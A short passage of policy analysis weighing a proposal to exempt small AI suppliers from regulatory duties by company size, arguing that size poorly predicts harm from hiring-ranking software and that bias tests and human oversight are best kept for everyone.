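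The main argument against Mazzini's tiers is that a company's size is a poor guide to how much harm its software can do. A hotel chain could run 50,000 applications a year through a product made by three people, and a biased ranking from that product would hurt applicants as much as one from a large supplier. Mazzini accepts that small companies can build harmful systems. The EU's law on online platforms exempts small companies from many duties, but size is a better guide to harm there because a small platform usually has few users.

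Small companies might also lose customers if they were exempt. The hotel chain would still have to oversee the ranking and answer for any discrimination, but it might not get the test results and documentation it needs to do so. A cautious buyer would then choose a larger supplier, as participants in Reinhardt's 2018 workshop said had happened under the GDPR. Tiers would work better if they reduced the paperwork, especially for quality management, but kept the bias tests and human oversight for everyone.
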